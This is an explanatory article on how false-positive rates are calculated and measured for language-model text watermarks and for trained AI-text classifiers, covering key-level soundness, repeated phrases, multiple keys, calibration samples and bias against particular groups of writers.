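$$\max_\pi \sum_{b,j} \pi(b,j)\,G_{bj} \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, P^{\mathrm{blk}} \otimes \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\big) \le \beta H(P)$$

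To keep the watermark unbiased, each row must add up to the model's own probability for that block, $P^{\mathrm{blk}}_b$, and each of the $m$ columns must add up to $1/m$. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the table is from one in which blocks and columns are independent. It equals how much knowing the column reduces the entropy of the block choice, on average. This kind of problem is called optimal transport because it resembles planning shipments from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost.

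Finally, the key selects one column, which in the example gives the three blocks probabilities of 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The software draws a block at random with these probabilities, then draws a word from that block in the model's original proportions. Here it draws "cold", whose probability under this column rises from 25% to 49%, while that of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. The entropy of the choice falls by about a fifth, from 2.43 to 1.96 bits. Another column or key might remove more or less, because the budget limits only the average loss.

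At a loss of 0.47 bits per step, the key would reach the theoretical minimum of 17.5 bits after 38 tokens.

For each word, the detector looks up the keyed number in the cell where the word's block meets the column that the key selected. It converts the number into a value $Y$ that is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, and adds up $-\ln(1-Y)$ over the text. This sum is the Gumbel-max score, with the same Gamma distribution and thresholds of about 234 and 275 for 200 tokens. The budget affects only how far a watermarked text's score is likely to exceed them.

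The textGrain detector counts only the first occurrence of each context, because a repeated phrase would otherwise count the same keyed numbers several times. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, the simple sum can detect the mark in long texts whenever any test based on these scores can. A better test could improve detection more for Gumbel-max than for textGrain, but the Gumbel-max mark is also detectable in some predictable or heavily edited texts where textGrain's is not. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute textGrain's disadvantage in these texts to its limited number of columns, not to the entropy budget itself.

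### Several keys at once

Another way to restore variety is to use more than one key. Meta's first TextSeal watermark picks one of two keys at random for each token's race. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores from both. Only one of the two scores carries a signal, so averaging halves the excess over chance but reduces the random variation only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The detector therefore needs about twice as many tokens to reach the same $z$ score.

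TextSeal2 avoids this loss by merging the keys before the race. It converts a word's two keyed numbers into values on a bell curve, then adds them and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ to get a single value of the same kind. It mixes in fresh noise, using a technique from AutoMark, a watermark by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, and runs the race on the result. A parameter $\rho$ sets the proportion of keyed value to noise, from $\rho = 0$, where the choice is pure chance, to $\rho = 1$, where the keys determine it completely. Sander and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of the entropy.

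The detector scores only the merged keys, not the noise, so its score has the same exponential distribution under the null hypothesis whatever $\rho$ the provider chooses. Meta could also publish one of the two keys so that anyone could run a weaker test, and keep the other key for the full test.

Speculative decoding, which many providers use to save time, creates a related problem. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. Earlier watermarks drew the replacement with a second key or with fresh noise. In one experiment by Sander and colleagues, the last tokens of these rounds made up 37% of the text, so much of the signal was split or lost. TextSeal2 instead runs a second race among the losing words over what remains of their lanes. The replacement then carries the mark of the same keys, and detection doesn't require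 knowing where each round ended. The null distribution stays the same because it describes texts written without the keys.

The French company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026, describing a further variation, the Keyrings watermark, and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings runs the Gumbel-max race with several sets of keys and picks one set at random for each request without revealing which. Two people who type the same prompt will therefore usually get different answers. Mistral tried between 1 and 64 sets, and can add the noise from AutoMark to vary the answers further.

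A detector does not know which keys a request used, and its p-value has to account for that. If it tried 64 sets of keys and kept the smallest p-value, it would have to multiply that value by 64 to stay within the stated false-positive rate.

TextOrca returns what Mistral calls a conservative p-value, meaning it is never smaller than the true probability under the null hypothesis. The real false-positive rate may therefore be lower than the stated rate, but not higher. Mistral needs no sample of human writing to calibrate it.

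The calculation starts from scores that follow an exponential distribution. TextOrca sorts tokens into bins by probability and weights each bin separately, so that predictable tokens, which add much noise and little signal, count for less. TextSeal also has a weighted test, with weights between 0.1 and 1 that depend on another language model's estimate of the entropy at each step. Because these weights do not use the key, they do not favour any outcome under the null hypothesis, but the weighted total no longer follows a plain Gamma distribution.

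TextSeal compares its weighted total with a Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. TextOrca uses a formula for the tail of the weighted sum itself. The difference is easiest to see with only two tokens, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the exact probability of a total of at least $x$ is

$$P(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 \ge x) = \frac{w_1 e^{-x/w_1} - w_2 e^{-x/w_2}}{w_1 - w_2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.2, a total of 4.83 has a true p-value of 1%, and the matching Gamma distribution approximates this as 0.9%. At a total of 14.04, the true p-value is one in a million, but the approximation gives about 0.3 in a million. The gap is much smaller over 200 tokens, but this kind of approximation still produces more false positives than the threshold allows when the threshold is very strict.

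Mistral also wrote proofs of the method's guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These proofs rule out mathematical errors in deriving the stated p-value from the assumptions about the key.

### Calculated thresholds and fitted ones

The table compares the thresholds for 200 scored tokens. All of them follow from the randomness of the key, without any sample text.

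| Scheme | Score | Average without the key | Threshold for 1% | Threshold for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, half the vocabulary green | Green tokens | 100 | 117 | 134 |
| Gumbel-max | Sum of $-\ln(1-u)$ | 200 | 234 | 275 |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds, unweighted | Ones among 6,000 bits | 3,000 | 3,091 | 3,185 |
| textGrain | Sum of $-\ln(1-Y)$ | 200 | 234 | 275 |
| Keyrings with TextOrca | Weighted sum | Depends on the weights | p-value of 0.01 | p-value of 0.000001 |

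A company may fit a threshold to sample text even when it could calculate one. The SynthID-Text detector that Google released, which has an "uncertain" band, is itself a small model. The operator trains it on marked and unmarked text for a particular key, then tests it on samples to set the two thresholds. Its false-positive rate is therefore measured, although the underlying bits are fair coin tosses. Anthropic's explanation of its own version doesn't specify the score or the threshold.

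For textGrain, the Gamma distribution gives a threshold using only the key. Rijo reports that OpenAI states its detection rates at a "target" false-positive rate of 1%, which could refer to either a calculated threshold or a fitted one.

Meta's researchers derive the Gamma distribution for TextSeal2, but they also write that "no closed-form null is exact in practice". For their comparisons, they scored 10,000 unwatermarked answers under ten different keys and set every detector's threshold so that one in a thousand of the resulting 100,000 p-values fell below it. A sample of that size is too small to check a false positive rate of one in a million.

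To set a watermark detector's threshold, developers can test one human-written text under a million random keys and count how often the detector flags it. A classifier has no key to vary, so its developers need more human-written texts.

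## When the computed false-positive rate does not hold

The false-positive rate calculated for a text watermark is an average over the keys the provider might draw. The provider draws only one key and uses it to test millions of texts, and the actual rate on those texts can be far from the calculated one.

### One key, many texts

Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), in *AutoMark*, call the property that the calculation establishes "soundness over the key". If $P_\xi(\omega)$ is the p-value of text $\omega$ under key $\xi$, then for every text and every threshold $\alpha$

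$$\Pr_{\xi}\big[P_\xi(\omega) \le \alpha\big] \le \alpha$$

The computed false-positive rate is the probability that a randomly drawn key flags a given human text. It does not limit the share of human texts that one particular key flags.

They illustrate the gap with a deliberately bad watermark. The key randomly divides the vocabulary into a hundred classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. Over the random choice of key, each text has a 1% chance of being flagged, so the formula holds for $\alpha = 0.01$. But suppose 80% of human texts end in a full stop. One key in a hundred puts the full stop in the first class and flags at least 80% of human texts, while the other keys flag about 0.2% on average.

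In a real watermark, no single token decides the result, but texts that share phrases still tend to get the same result. A company might put the same 100-token confidentiality notice under 100 tokens of fresh text in every email. The threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% is again 117 green tokens out of 200. About one key in 35 makes 60 or more of the notice's tokens green. If exactly 60 are green, an email needs only 57 green tokens among its other 100 to be flagged, and nearly 10% of the company's emails will reach that by chance. If only 40 are green, an email needs 77, so the detector flags practically none. The false-positive rate averaged over all keys is still 1%, but flags on fifty such emails are much weaker evidence of a watermark than flags on fifty unrelated texts.

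Ordinary language causes a milder version of the same problem, because some word sequences are common everywhere. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a fixed key can shift the green share of unmarked text from 50% to, say, 50.5%. In a 200-token email, that shift raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.4%. But the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with its square root, so the rate would be about 9% at 10,000 scored tokens and about 80% at 100,000.

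One remedy is to test several keys before choosing one. That paper tested 50 candidate keys for each configuration on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters, and kept the key whose p-values were closest to uniform. This rules out keys that work badly on ordinary prose, but 100 short texts can't reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 texts, or only in legal notices.

Gloaguen and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, "soundness given a key". For any population of unmarked texts, the probability of drawing a key whose false-positive rate on that population exceeds $\alpha$ should be at most $\beta$. A provider can achieve this by dividing every p-value by $\beta$. This works because if the false-positive rate averages at most 0.05% over all keys, at most one key in 20 can have a rate above 1%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the provider flags at a raw p-value of 0.0005 instead of 0.01, which raises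 the threshold for a 200-token email from 117 green tokens to 124. The guarantee holds for each population separately, so a key whose false-positive rate is below $\alpha$ on English news might still exceed it on Turkish contracts.

They built this requirement into an automated test and used it to screen existing schemes and more than 50 watermarks designed by AI agents. The test draws many keys, runs each on its own set of unmarked texts, and counts the keys with suspiciously many flags. The Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text configurations they tried failed, while Meta's TextSeal passed. Google may use other settings for Gemini, so this does not show that Gemini's detector fails. Only the designs by one model, GPT-6 Astra, came with a proof that they meet the requirement, but this guarantee reduced detection. When the researchers loosened the p-values of its best design until it only just passed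 the test, the detector caught 13 to 15 percentage points more of the paraphrased texts.

### Repeated phrases

The computed false-positive rate is wrong even as an average over keys if the detector counts the same evidence twice. When a phrase occurs twice in a text, its tokens have the same preceding words, so the hash function gives them the same colours both times.

Suppose a 200-token text consists of one 20-token formula repeated ten times, and 13 of the 20 tokens are green. An unmarked formula has at least 13 green tokens under about 13% of keys, but a detector that counts every repetition finds 130 green tokens out of 200 and computes a p-value of about 0.000013.

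*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports an even more extreme example from real text. The green-list test gave a p-value of $10^{-21}$ to an unwatermarked text about a genus of thrips (small insects), in which one sentence is followed by a long run of line breaks. Bulleted lists and other formatted text carry the same risk.

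Good prose also repeats itself. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) cite Gatsby's "Why of course you can!", said twice in a row, and Mark Antony's refrain about Brutus in *Julius Caesar*. They call the repeated hash inputs pseudorandom collisions. Collisions are more frequent when the hash uses fewer preceding words and when the text is predictable, as computer code is. Hashing more preceding words reduces collisions, but each edited word then corrupts the scores of more of the words after it.

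Counting each piece of evidence only once is the better remedy, and OpenAI's textGrain detector also does this. Fernandez and colleagues tried two rules. The first skips a token if its context has already appeared in the text. The second skips a token only if the same token has already followed the same context, so it keeps more of the evidence. The second rule is safe under the null hypothesis for the green-list and Gumbel-max schemes, because a different token after the same context has its own keyed number.

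Cai and colleagues later gave this rule a theoretical basis. They proved that, for Gumbel-max, the detector that performs best in the least favourable case discards repeated scores, if such a detector exists. Removing duplicates to reduce false alarms therefore need not weaken detection. For another scheme, the inverse-transform watermark, discarding repeats does no harm, but the best detector must also allow for different tokens that share the same keyed numbers.

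### Far out in the tail

A third error comes from assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, as early detectors did when they converted scores to p-values. The approximation works well near the middle of the distribution but is worst far out in the tail, where the strict thresholds lie.

For Gumbel-max watermarks, the normal approximation understates how often unmarked text is flagged, and the relative error is larger for stricter thresholds and shorter texts. With 200 tokens, the approximation sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at a total score of about 233, but the true rate is 1.3%. For a target of one in a million, it sets the threshold at about 267, where the true rate is seven or eight in a million. With only 50 tokens, the same target gives a true rate of about 29 in a million.

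Fernandez and colleagues were the first to check such rates on a large scale, as earlier work had used only around 500 unmarked texts. They took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and tested each under ten keys, which gave a million results for every scheme and context length. With the normal approximation, the detectors flagged far more passages than the stated rates allowed. They then switched to exact tests, based on the binomial distribution for green tokens and the Gamma distribution for Gumbel-max. This narrowed the gap, but repetition kept the rates too high. Once they also removed duplicates, the measured rates matched the calculated ones, except for a slight excess when the hash used no preceding words.

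### What a million texts can show

Two recent studies used both repairs on a similar scale. One of them, *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), ran its detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. The measured false-positive rate closely followed the stated rate down to about one in 10,000, and the version that gives predictable tokens less weight also stayed within its stated rate. A million passages should produce about 100 false positives at a rate of one in 10,000, which is enough to measure the rate fairly well, but only about one at a rate of one in a million, which is too few.

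In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a green-list watermark that lets an organisation have its documents tested without showing them to the provider. They compared their detector with two older green-list variants, LeftHash and SelfHash, on a million unmarked texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. LeftHash hashes one preceding token, while SelfHash hashes four preceding tokens and the candidate token itself.

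| Stated rate | False positives expected | VOW | LeftHash | SelfHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,113 | 10,939 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 747 | 1,218 | 1,514 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 75 | 139 | 409 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 136 |

VOW's measured false-positive rate stays below its stated rate throughout. Some shortfall is normal because an exact test must round its threshold up to a whole number of green tokens. Six false positives are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 14 in a million at 95% confidence, so the stated rate of 10 in a million could be right or somewhat too high.

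The SelfHash column shows that checks at lax thresholds can mislead. At 1%, SelfHash produced fewer false positives than expected, and a developer who stopped there would have judged it safe. At one in 100,000, it produced nearly 14 times as many as expected. Developers therefore have to check calibration, the agreement between the stated and the measured rate, near the threshold that the operator will use.

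Most developers test far fewer texts. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for models that fill in the words of a text in no fixed order. Its detector flags scores more than four standard deviations above the mean, which would happen about 3 times in 100,000 under a normal distribution. It flagged none of the 500 human-written web texts tested.

As with the 46 audio clips tested on AudioSeal, zero errors do not mean a rate of zero. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no false positives in $n$ independent texts is

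$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

If a detector's true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ unmarked texts is about $e^{-fn}$. This chance falls to 5% when $fn = \ln 20$, or about 3. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one error, so when a test finds none, the upper limit on $f$ at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. For 500 texts, this limit is 0.6%. Arabi and colleagues report 0.74% because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces 3 with about 3.7. Under either limit, the true rate could still be some 200 times the theoretical one. To support a rate of one in a million, a developer would need to test three million unmarked texts without a single error.

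This caution is justified, because in their own test with the vocabulary of a second model, Dream, the same threshold flagged 1% of 300 human-written texts, about 300 times the theoretical rate. Strings of random tokens scored as the theory predicts, so the excess came from the structure of natural language. TANGO gives words with similar meanings the same colour so that the mark can survive when a word is replaced by a synonym. As a result, the colours of neighbouring words are not independent. In a variant that grouped words even more closely by meaning, the false-positive rate reached 30.5% with three colours and 60% with two. Arabi and colleagues therefore advise setting the threshold on unmarked text for every new model, which gives up the main advantage of a keyed test over a trained classifier.

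The evidence for exact tests without duplicates is much better than this, but it comes from tests on encyclopedia articles and web pages. Invoices, legal notices and form letters share far more wording. The $3/n$ rule assumes independent texts, so a thousand copies of one template count for little more than a single text. A provider that wants to act on such documents has to test its own key on them.

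### One text, many keys

A detector can also be perfectly calibrated for each key and still raise too many false alarms, if the operator tries many keys on every text. With $M$ independent keys and a false-positive rate of $p$ for each, the probability that an unmarked text matches at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

The table's last column gives the number of green tokens a 200-token text must contain for this overall probability to be at most one in a million.

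| Keys tried | False match, 1% per key | False match, one in a million per key | Green tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 134 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.002% | 138 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 0.1% | 143 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 1% | 145 |

The keys may belong to different companies, models or customers. If a social network sends every post to 20 providers and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, 18% of the posts that people wrote themselves will be flagged by at least one provider. Old keys also add to the number of tests. Arabi and colleagues recommend changing keys regularly so that attackers can't collect many texts marked with the same one, and they note that the detector must then test each text against every key still in use.

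Searching within a text has a similar effect. To find a machine-written paragraph in a long report, TextSeal tests windows of different lengths, about 640 of them in a document of 8,000 tokens, and compares three search strategies. Correcting for the number of windows and strategies raises a p-value of one in a million for the best window to about 0.002.

The last column of the table shows that a provider can compensate for 10,000 keys by requiring 11 more green tokens, but the detector then misses more texts. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 marked texts each, on average 149 tokens long, and calculated how often the detector would name the right user at an overall false-positive rate of one in a million. With the green-list scheme, the share of texts traced to the right user fell from 69% among 10 users to 55% among 10,000. With Gumbel-max, it fell from 61% to 46%.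 At such a strict threshold, the detector never named the wrong user for a text it flagged.

False positives increase with the number of users' keys unless the threshold is made stricter. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, studied detectors that use the best score among all users' keys both to decide whether a text is watermarked and to identify the user. The false-positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. They tuned their thresholds on sample texts rather than fixing a false-positive rate in advance, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves, which no provider could accept.

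The proposed Dual Watermark separates detecting a watermark from identifying the user. A hash of the preceding words determines whether each token carries a general mark, which is the same for every user, or the user's own mark. The detector first tests for the general mark, which takes a single key regardless of the number of users, and uses the personal marks only to find the user. A hybrid version flags a text only if both the general score and the best personal score are high enough. Its false-positive rate varied between 9.5% and 17.3% and did not rise with the number of keys.

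The split leaves fewer tokens to identify the user. With 2,000 keys, the hybrid was right about both the mark and the user in 68.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the ordinary detector. A provider can also keep the ordinary design and correct its p-values for the number of keys, but it would then miss more marked texts, even when it only wanted to know whether its model had written them. With the hybrid, it can check that without correcting for 2,000 keys, and it needs to identify the account only after finding the general mark.

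## What the false-positive rate of a trained classifier means

Developers measure a trained classifier's false-positive rate on a particular sample of human writing, and the rate can be many times higher on other people's writing.

### Learning from two piles of text

Most classifiers are supervised, which means that they learn from labelled examples. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that a plain recipe matches or beats several specialised designs:

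1. Collect many texts and label each one "human" or "machine".
2. Feed each text to RoBERTa, a small language model for analysing text, which turns it into a list of numbers. An added layer turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to bring the scores closer to the labels. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs far more than a narrow one.
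4. Repeat this over the whole collection, then choose a threshold for flagging.

A trained classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human texts from the machine texts in its training data, which may be something other than authorship. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained classifiers on Kazakh texts in which the machine passages tended to be shorter than the human ones. At the default threshold of 0.5, one classifier wrongly flagged 7.6% of new human passages at full length, but 24.4% when passages were cut to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes this partly to the difference in length. A much simpler classifier, which used only 23 surface statistics such as variation in sentence length and punctuation rate, ranked the texts almost as well. One reason may be that the human passages were excerpts from web pages, while the machine passages were complete compositions.

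Developers can reduce false positives by running a first version of the classifier over a large store of human text, picking out the passages it wrongly flags, and training it again with these included. They can also have a language model write a counterpart to each passage on the same subject and at the same length, so that the classifier can't use either to tell them apart. But this method only corrects mistakes on the kinds of writing in the store. If the store contains no invoices, for example, the developers won't find out that the classifier wrongly flags them.

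### Measuring predictability

A second family of methods needs no labelled machine text. These methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability $P$, the word's "surprise" is $-\log_2 P$ bits. The average over a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Researchers often report a text's perplexity, $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average number of bits per word. A word with a probability of one half contributes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1% contributes 6.6 bits. When a model generates the text, $\ell$ is close to the average entropy of its word choices. People choose improbable words more often, so $\ell$ is usually higher for their texts, and the detector flags texts with a low $\ell$.

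Text on some subjects is harder to predict, whether a person or a model wrote it. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this type, adjusts for this with two related models. It divides the text's average surprise under one model by the average surprise under that same model if the other model had chosen each word.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars alongside a supervised classifier, the open version of the commercial detector Pangram. The tools' false positives were almost independent: both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Acting only when both tools flagged a page would therefore have given a false-positive rate of about 0.3% on these pages. This rule would also miss more machine text. On a benchmark of machine texts, each tool alone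 caught about 72%, and the reported correlation between their misses implies that both would catch only about 58%.

Predictability to a language model is also weak evidence of AI writing when a text is formulaic or famous. Lelong reports in *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector* that the British professor Sam Illingworth gave a detector the first pages of *Moby-Dick*, and it classified 44% of the novel as written with AI. Whatever method that detector used, one that scores predictability can easily mistake a well-known opening for AI writing, because the passage probably appeared many times in the language model's training data.

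### The sample behind the threshold

Both families produce a score, and developers need human text to choose a threshold for it. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors, describes a search that starts at a threshold of 0.5, counts the share of human texts flagged, and adjusts the threshold to bring that share closer to the target rate. Whenever the search overshoots, it reverses direction and halves the step. It stops when the rate is within 0.05 percentage points of the target. Without this adjustment, at commonly used thresholds, neural classifiers flagged at least 1% of the benchmark's human texts and often more than 10%.

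A small sample makes the threshold imprecise. Ozaman set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on 391 human passages and calculated that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not help with other kinds of text.

Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on English benchmark text, then ran the model on web pages captured before 2022, when very little machine text was online. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages in English and another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them and that one template can cause errors on all the pages that use it.

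Classifiers trained on English can fail completely in another language. Ozaman tested five popular free ones on machine-written Kazakh passages and human ones from before ChatGPT. TMR RoBERTa flagged 81.4% of the human passages and tended to score human text higher than machine text. HC3 RoBERTa flagged no passages of either kind. When Ozaman reset the thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on Kazakh text, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

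Genre also affects false positives within one language. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports false positives on technical texts, whose narrow vocabulary can resemble machine writing. It also reports that the features that work best in one domain are the most likely to fail in another.

Shen and colleagues measured this by training their classifier on nine kinds of text and testing it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. Of 5,000 human texts from the unfamiliar domains, 60.4% received a score of at least 0.95, which indicates near certainty that a machine wrote the text. Yet the classifier's average AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's quality, was a respectable 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low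 false-positive rate, because a detector that gave every human text 0.96 and every machine text 0.99 would have a perfect AUROC but would flag every human text at any ordinary threshold.

The year a text was written also matters. Developers usually take their human examples from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because they can't be sure who wrote later texts. People who read chatbot prose every day may since have picked up some of its habits, and developers can't tell from tests on older text whether this has raised the false-positive rate.

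### From OpenAI's classifier to commercial detectors

In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that, according to the company, caught 26% of the machine-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones (quoted in the forum thread *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*). OpenAI advised against relying on it for texts under 1,000 characters and warned that it was sometimes extremely confident in wrong predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that OpenAI withdrew the classifier within six months. The article also reports that Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays, claimed a false-positive rate of 1% when it launched its detector, then acknowledged that the rate could be up to four times higher in some cases.

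Two years later, the best commercial tools did far better. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a matching set. They then tested three commercial detectors and an old free one, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

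They also introduced a policy cap, a ceiling on the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts a detector flags. The user chooses the cap, sets each detector's threshold to stay within it, and compares how many machine texts each detector misses. The ranges in the table cover the four language models.

| Detector | Human texts flagged at threshold 0.5 | Machine texts missed, 0.5% ceiling | Machine texts missed, 1% ceiling |
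|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate, despite its good result in the next column, comes from how its scores are distributed. It flagged the same 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so its scores must lie almost entirely at the two ends of the scale. That left it with a false-positive rate of either 0.7% or zero, so it could meet a ceiling of 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

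Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every tool look more accurate than it would on new text. Their sample is also too small to test the strictest ceiling they tried, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. At that setting, Pangram flagged one of the 1,992 human passages, which is already five times the ceiling. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which have little in common with business email. On passages of fewer than 50 words, the false-positive rate rose to as much as 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the genre.

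Visokay and colleagues provide a better check on Pangram, because they tested its newer commercial version at the company's own threshold on 20,100 random old web pages. It flagged two, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about three in 10,000 for such pages. The open Pangram model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, so even two classifiers from one developer can have false-positive rates that differ by a factor of several hundred.

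In *Who wrote this?* (2026), Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt tested Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram on 160 long papers. Forty were graduate theses written before ChatGPT by non-native speakers of English, according to *A flag is not a verdict* (2026), a training module on AI detection. Copyleaks and Pangram found no machine text in any of the theses. Turnitin found none in 37 and gave no figure for the other three, because it withholds scores between 0% and 20%. GPTZero attributed between 1% and 5% of each thesis to a machine, which still counts as human on the study's scale.

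No false alarms in 40 theses is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 7%, by the same reasoning as for watermarks. A tool that seldom flags anything will also have a low false-positive rate, and three of the tools missed most of the machine-written text. When the researchers had GPT-4o's deep-research mode write 40 complete papers, GPTZero and Copyleaks attributed only 14% of the text to a machine on average, and Turnitin either reported 0% or withheld its score. Pangram's average was 86%.

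Together, these studies show that the 9% false-positive rate of OpenAI's classifier is a poor guide to the rates of the leading commercial detectors, at least on ordinary English prose of more than 50 words. Free classifiers, which institutions can download and use at their default settings, may have rates above 9%.

### Which writers get flagged

The best-known objection to classifiers also dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues found that seven early detectors were heavily biased against non-native writers of English. The bias may come from the detectors' methods, since a writer with a smaller vocabulary tends to choose more common words, which are easier for a language model to predict. *Who Writes What* (2025) cites linguistic research showing that native and non-native writers differ in vocabulary variety and grammatical complexity, so a classifier trained mostly on one group may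 misjudge the other.

Later evidence is mixed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues, who found that sixteen systems more often labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written. But Ozaman cites a Czech replication that found no systematic bias, and the 40 theses show no sign of it either.

Part of the disagreement may come from thresholds. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares ten groups of human texts after setting each detector to catch 90% of machine text. At that setting, the detectors most often flagged academic prose and formal essays by native speakers, and seldom flagged informal or dialect writing. One detector flagged 46.5% of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default threshold, and none at the adjusted one. The apparent bias against Hinglish thus came from a badly set threshold, but adjusting it did not protect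 formal writers.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that part of the difference between groups may come from the conditions in which they usually write, because a formal style and a rigid template can make anyone's text look more machine-like. A learner's exam essay, for example, often follows a prescribed structure. If this is right, the people most at risk of being wrongly flagged in a search for fraud are those who write formal, repetitive business letters, whatever their first language.

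### How far imitation could go

All these measurements concern particular models and tools. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), derived a limit that applies to every detector, however good. It depends on the total variation distance between machine text $\mathcal{M}$ and human text $\mathcal{H}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts $A$:

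$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{H}) = \max_A \big|\mathcal{M}(A) - \mathcal{H}(A)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if machines and people write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. The texts that a detector flags are one such set $A$. The detector's detection rate is $\mathcal{M}(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $\mathcal{H}(A)$, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV.

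AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate $x$. At each point, the detection rate is at most $x + \mathrm{TV}$, and it can't exceed 1. The area is therefore at most

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(1,\,x+\mathrm{TV})\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
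|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the statistical distance between human and machine text shrinks as models improve, and that people can evade detection by having a model imitate human writing, which shrinks it further. The mathematics is sound, but the actual distance has to be measured. In the corpus of Jabarian and Imas, Pangram caught more than 99% of machine texts while flagging 0.5% of human ones, which implies a distance of about 0.99. The undisguised output of 2025 models was therefore far from the limit at which detection becomes impossible.

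The same inequality puts a floor under the false positives of a particular group of writers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states it as

$$\text{false-positive rate of the group} \ge \text{detection rate} - \mathrm{TV}(\text{group},\,\text{machine})$$

If the distance between a group's writing and machine text is 0.8, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must also flag at least 10% of the group's writing. Retraining cannot bring that rate below 10% unless the detector also catches less machine text. The distance may be large for the whole population but small for people who write standard contract clauses.

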